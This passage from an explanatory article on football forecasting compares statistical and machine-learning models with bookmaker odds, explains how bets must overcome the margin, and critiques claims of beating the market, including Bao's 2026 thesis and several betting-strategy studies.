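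| Similar model fitted to shots on target | 2,660 | 5.0% | – | 3.5% |
| Adaptive Glicko-2, Premier League, 2013–16 | 1,140 | 2.23% | 2.82% | 1.35% |

The smaller RPS gap in the last row doesn't show that Glicko-2 is the better method, because the leagues, seasons and odds all differ. That row's Brier score is also on a different scale from the usual three-outcome version, so its percentage is hard to compare with the others.

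Pitcan's comparison is more informative because it uses closing odds where available and reports the uncertainty. The Dixon–Coles model had an RPS of 0.1972 and the odds had 0.1905, a difference of 0.0067 (95% interval 0.0046 to 0.0088). A forecast from past result frequencies scored 0.2318, so the model achieved 84% of the odds' improvement over that baseline. The odds predicted 54.8% of results correctly and the model 53.4%, a difference of about 37 matches over seven seasons.

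The odds were ahead in all seven seasons, by 0.0044 to 0.0101. Luck alone could produce that much variation between seasons. A gap of 0.0067 is easy to detect by the standards of football forecasting. Judging by the width of Pitcan's interval, about 530 matches would usually be enough to detect it.

The odds forecast better than the model because they better distinguished between matches for which the model gave similar forecasts, not because the model was poorly calibrated. Pitcan compared each forecast with how often the home team won, using a slope that equals 1 when the probabilities are neither too cautious nor too extreme. The slope was 0.995 for the model and 1.103 for the odds, so the odds were slightly too cautious, as they would be if some favourite–longshot bias remained after Shin's correction.

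Other comparisons gave similar results. Hubáček compared Bet365's odds with boosted trees that used only past scores. Over more than 22,000 matches, the odds were clearly better. Average bookmaker odds also came first in the 2023 Challenge. Neither Schröder and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues found a language model that reliably beat the odds at the 2026 World Cup.

The gap between bookmakers and models may once have been smaller. Hubáček cites a 2005 study by Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, which found that bookmakers predicted roughly 10,000 matches about as well as a statistical model did.

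### Does a model add anything to the odds?

A model can be less accurate than the odds and still contain information they lack. To test for this, Pitcan combined the two forecasts. For each result, the combined probability is proportional to:

- (probability from the odds)^(1 − w) × (probability from the model)^w

The weight w runs from 0, where the forecast uses only the odds, to 1, where it uses only the model. Suppose the odds imply probabilities of 50%, 27% and 23%, and the model gives 40%, 28% and 32%. With a weight of 0.25, the combined forecast is 47.5%, 27.4% and 25.1%.

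Pitcan chose the weight that gave the lowest log loss on 2,280 matches from 2013 to 2019, which was zero. Any positive weight also made the forecast worse on the later test matches.

When Pitcan combined the model fitted to shots on target with the goals model, the shots model had a weight of 0.35, so shots contained information that goals lacked. Its weight was again zero when he combined it with the odds. Bettors seem to have used both kinds of information already.

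Wheatcroft's study, described earlier, found that adding predicted shots and corners to the odds improved log loss by 0.0013. This is compatible with Pitcan's finding, because Wheatcroft had nearly twenty times as many matches and Pitcan's test was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. Wheatcroft's 22 leagues also included smaller ones, where fewer people bet and the odds may be less accurate.

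### What a bet has to overcome

Even a model that adds some information may not make money, because a bet has to overcome the margin. Suppose a model gives Leeds a 24% chance of beating Liverpool, while the odds imply 21.8% by Shin's method. At odds of 4.37, the average return depends on the true chance:

- If it is 24%, the bet returns 0.24 × 4.37 = 1.049 per unit staked, a profit of 4.9%
- If it is 21.8%, the bet returns 0.952, a loss of 4.8%
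- If it is 22.9%, halfway between the two, the bet breaks even

The model must therefore be right about more than half of its disagreement with the odds. If it adds no information beyond the odds, as in Pitcan's test, bets chosen this way should lose money on average, however promising they look.

Dixon and Coles's rule was to bet when the model's probability divided by the bookmaker's exceeded a threshold. In the Leeds example the ratio is 1.10, and the bet breaks even at about 1.05. They reported a positive return on odds from 1995–96 when the threshold was high enough. But a high threshold leaves few bets, so luck has a large effect on the return. Picking the threshold after seeing the results will also overstate the profit.

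Betting returns are also a much noisier measure than RPS or log loss. If the Leeds bet had a true average profit of 4.9%, a bettor would need about 11,500 similar bets to detect it reliably. At odds of 2.00 and a true profit of 5%, the bettor would need about 3,100 bets, which would take more than eight Premier League seasons of betting on every match.

A large number of bets doesn't make returns reliable if many of them are on the same match. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* simulated 37,467 bets during matches and reported small profits, but all the bets came from 280 matches, so one late goal could decide hundreds of them. The paper presents its accuracy results as more reliable than its returns.

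### Examining a claim to beat the odds

*Data-Driven Decision Making in Sports Betting* (Bao, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bamberg, reports a model that slightly outperformed the bookmaker. Bao trained seven machine-learning models on Premier League matches from 2010 to 2024 and tested them on matches from August 2024 to October 2025. The best, a random forest, had an RPS of 0.1997, compared with about 0.2005 for the odds.

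Three of the model's 31 candidate features were the probabilities implied by the odds it was meant to beat, and Bao found that these were the most important features in the random forest. A model that has the odds as an input can match them by copying them. The other six models still did worse than the odds, including one that Bao says beat them.

The random forest's lead of 0.0008 over the odds, which the thesis misstates as 0.008, is also too small to be good evidence that the model is better. The reported accuracies imply 469 test matches. If the random forest differed from the odds half as much as Pitcan's model did, the standard error of the lead would be about 0.0013, and it would take roughly 9,000 matches to reliably detect a true lead of 0.0008. The random forest was also chosen as the best of seven models, which makes a small lead even more likely to be luck.

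The bookmaker odds in Bao's comparison may have been easier to beat than closing odds. Bao's data came from football-data.co.uk and included Bet365's odds, which Pitcan describes as opening odds in the same source.

Bao then tried several betting strategies on the test matches. The best one excluded bets on home teams and made a profit of 9.9% on 86 bets. At its average odds of 2.17, that return has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so it is consistent with no profit or a moderate loss. Adjusting the stakes to the model's estimated advantage raised the profit to 15.3%, but the bets were few and almost the same.

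A test over seven seasons, with the model retrained before each one, was less encouraging. The strategy lost 20.9% of the money staked in 2020 and 17.6% in 2023. Bao attributes the 2023 loss to an unusually high number of home wins, but any strategy that never backs home teams runs that risk. Bao's strategy made 9.8% in 2024, but he had chosen it using matches from that season.

Pitcan made a similar mistake in an earlier study, from 2018. He gave his models Bet365's odds as features, then compared their accuracy of 53.0% with the betting market's 55.3%. He now argues that if a model uses the odds as an input and still scores worse than the odds alone, it is discarding information.

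A programming error can also make a model appear to beat the odds. To check his code, Pitcan deliberately changed one line so that the model used slightly later information than it should have. RPS improved by 0.0123, nearly twice the gap between the original model and the odds, so the faulty model appeared to beat the odds easily.

### Many strategies, one history

Allerød and Bargisen took more precautions. They used Betfair prices for the top divisions of England, Spain, Germany, Italy and France from 2017 to 2025, and kept one season for choosing strategies and another for a final test. They trained boosted trees on features such as Elo ratings, points and rest time, and retrained them as the seasons went on.

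The basic betting strategies shrank the bankroll, the money set aside for betting, by 14.2% a year when the model's features excluded odds and by 8.1% when they included them. Betting only when the model's probability was at least 25 percentage points above the one implied by the exchange turned the loss into an average gain of up to 3.7% a year.

Restricting bets to odds below 2.00 raised the gain to 6.2% a year over the whole period, but the results got much worse in the final test season. Allerød and Bargisen conclude that they had probably fitted the strategy too closely to past matches. When they raised the limit to 2.50, the strategy made money in the final season, but they point out that choosing the limit after seeing the results isn't a fair test.

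They also repeatedly drew random samples from the returns of a strategy that gained 3.0% a year. The strategy lost money over the eight years in 20% of these samples. The real risk is higher because this calculation treats the strategy as if they had chosen it in advance. Removing the 1% of bets with the largest returns turned the gain into a small loss.

### Profiting from a less accurate model

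In principle, a bettor can make money with a model that is less accurate than the odds. Hubáček gives an example in which a team has a true chance of 60%, the odds imply 50% and the model gives 90%. The model is further from the truth, but it correctly identifies the bet as good value, since backing the team at odds of 2.00 earns an average profit of 20% of the stake.

Whether this works over many bets depends partly on the size of the stakes. The Kelly criterion is a rule for maximising the long-run growth of a bankroll. With no bookmaker margin, it divides the whole bankroll among the three results in proportion to the bettor's own probabilities. The average growth per match, on a logarithmic scale, is then:

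- Growth = log loss of the odds − log loss of the model

A bettor who follows this rule needs a lower log loss than the odds to grow their bankroll. Pitcan's model had a log loss of 0.9858, against 0.9620 for the odds, so the bankroll would shrink by about 2.4% per match even if the bookmaker took no margin. After 380 matches, about 0.01% of it would typically remain. Cautious bettors stake a fraction of the amount given by the rule, partly because they can't be sure of their probabilities.

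With small, equal stakes, a bettor only has to be right often enough about which side the odds undervalue. This is easier if the model's errors differ from those in the odds. In *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020), Hubáček and Gustav Šourek trained a neural network on basketball data and rewarded it both for accuracy and for differing from the odds. With stakes that balanced expected profit against risk, the model made statistically significant profits even though it was clearly less accurate than the odds.

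A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose the errors in the probabilities are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for the odds and 10 for the model. Betting on the side that the model rates higher than the odds do is then profitable before the margin only if the correlation between the two sets of errors is below 0.4. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average profit at roughly even odds is about 2.4%, and a margin of 3.6% would exceed it.

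In this simple case, the model would also improve a weighted average with the odds only if the correlation were below 0.4. A model that is much less accurate than the odds overall can still improve the forecast and make money, but only if it has information that the odds lack. The zero weight on Pitcan's model therefore suggests that it would have made no money with equal stakes either.

Allerød and Bargisen tried Hubáček and Šourek's approach on football. A stronger reward for differing from the odds was supposed to lower the correlation between the model's probabilities and the bookmaker's. At the setting they chose, the correlation was 0.92, higher than the 0.86 without any reward. The reward pushed the model's probabilities further from the odds, but a model can achieve that without any new information about the teams, by exaggerating the differences between them that the odds already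 show.

### Outlying odds and restricted accounts

A bettor can also look for a single bookmaker whose odds are out of line with the rest. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017), Lisandro Kaunitz and colleagues estimated each result's true probability from the odds of many bookmakers, rather than building a model, then bet where one bookmaker offered unusually high odds.

Suppose the combined odds imply a 21.8% chance of a Leeds win and most bookmakers offer odds of about 4.37. If one offers 5.00, a bet there returns an average of 0.218 × 5.00 = 1.09 times the stake, a profit of 9%. The bettor can make this profit without knowing more about football than the bookmakers as a group.

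Kaunitz and colleagues report profits in simulations and with real bets. These profits are evidence that individual bookmakers sometimes misprice a match, but they also depend on the combined odds being accurate. They give no reason to think that a model could beat closing odds. Hubáček cites a similar finding from the study of exchange prices, where betting was profitable in some cases when bookmakers' average odds were higher than the exchange's.

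These opportunities are hard to use for long. A bookmaker may correct unusual odds before a bettor can place the bet, and some unusual odds in historical data may be recording errors. Kaunitz and colleagues also describe discriminatory practices against successful bettors, and Bao notes that bookmakers lower the maximum stakes of consistent winners or close their accounts. A simulation that places every bet at full stake therefore overstates what a bettor could earn.

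Allerød and Bargisen used a betting exchange partly because a bookmaker could have excluded them if they had won. But the exchange charged 5% commission on winnings, so a bet at odds of 2.00 had to win 51.3% of the time to break even. A large bet on an exchange also needs other customers willing to take the opposite side.
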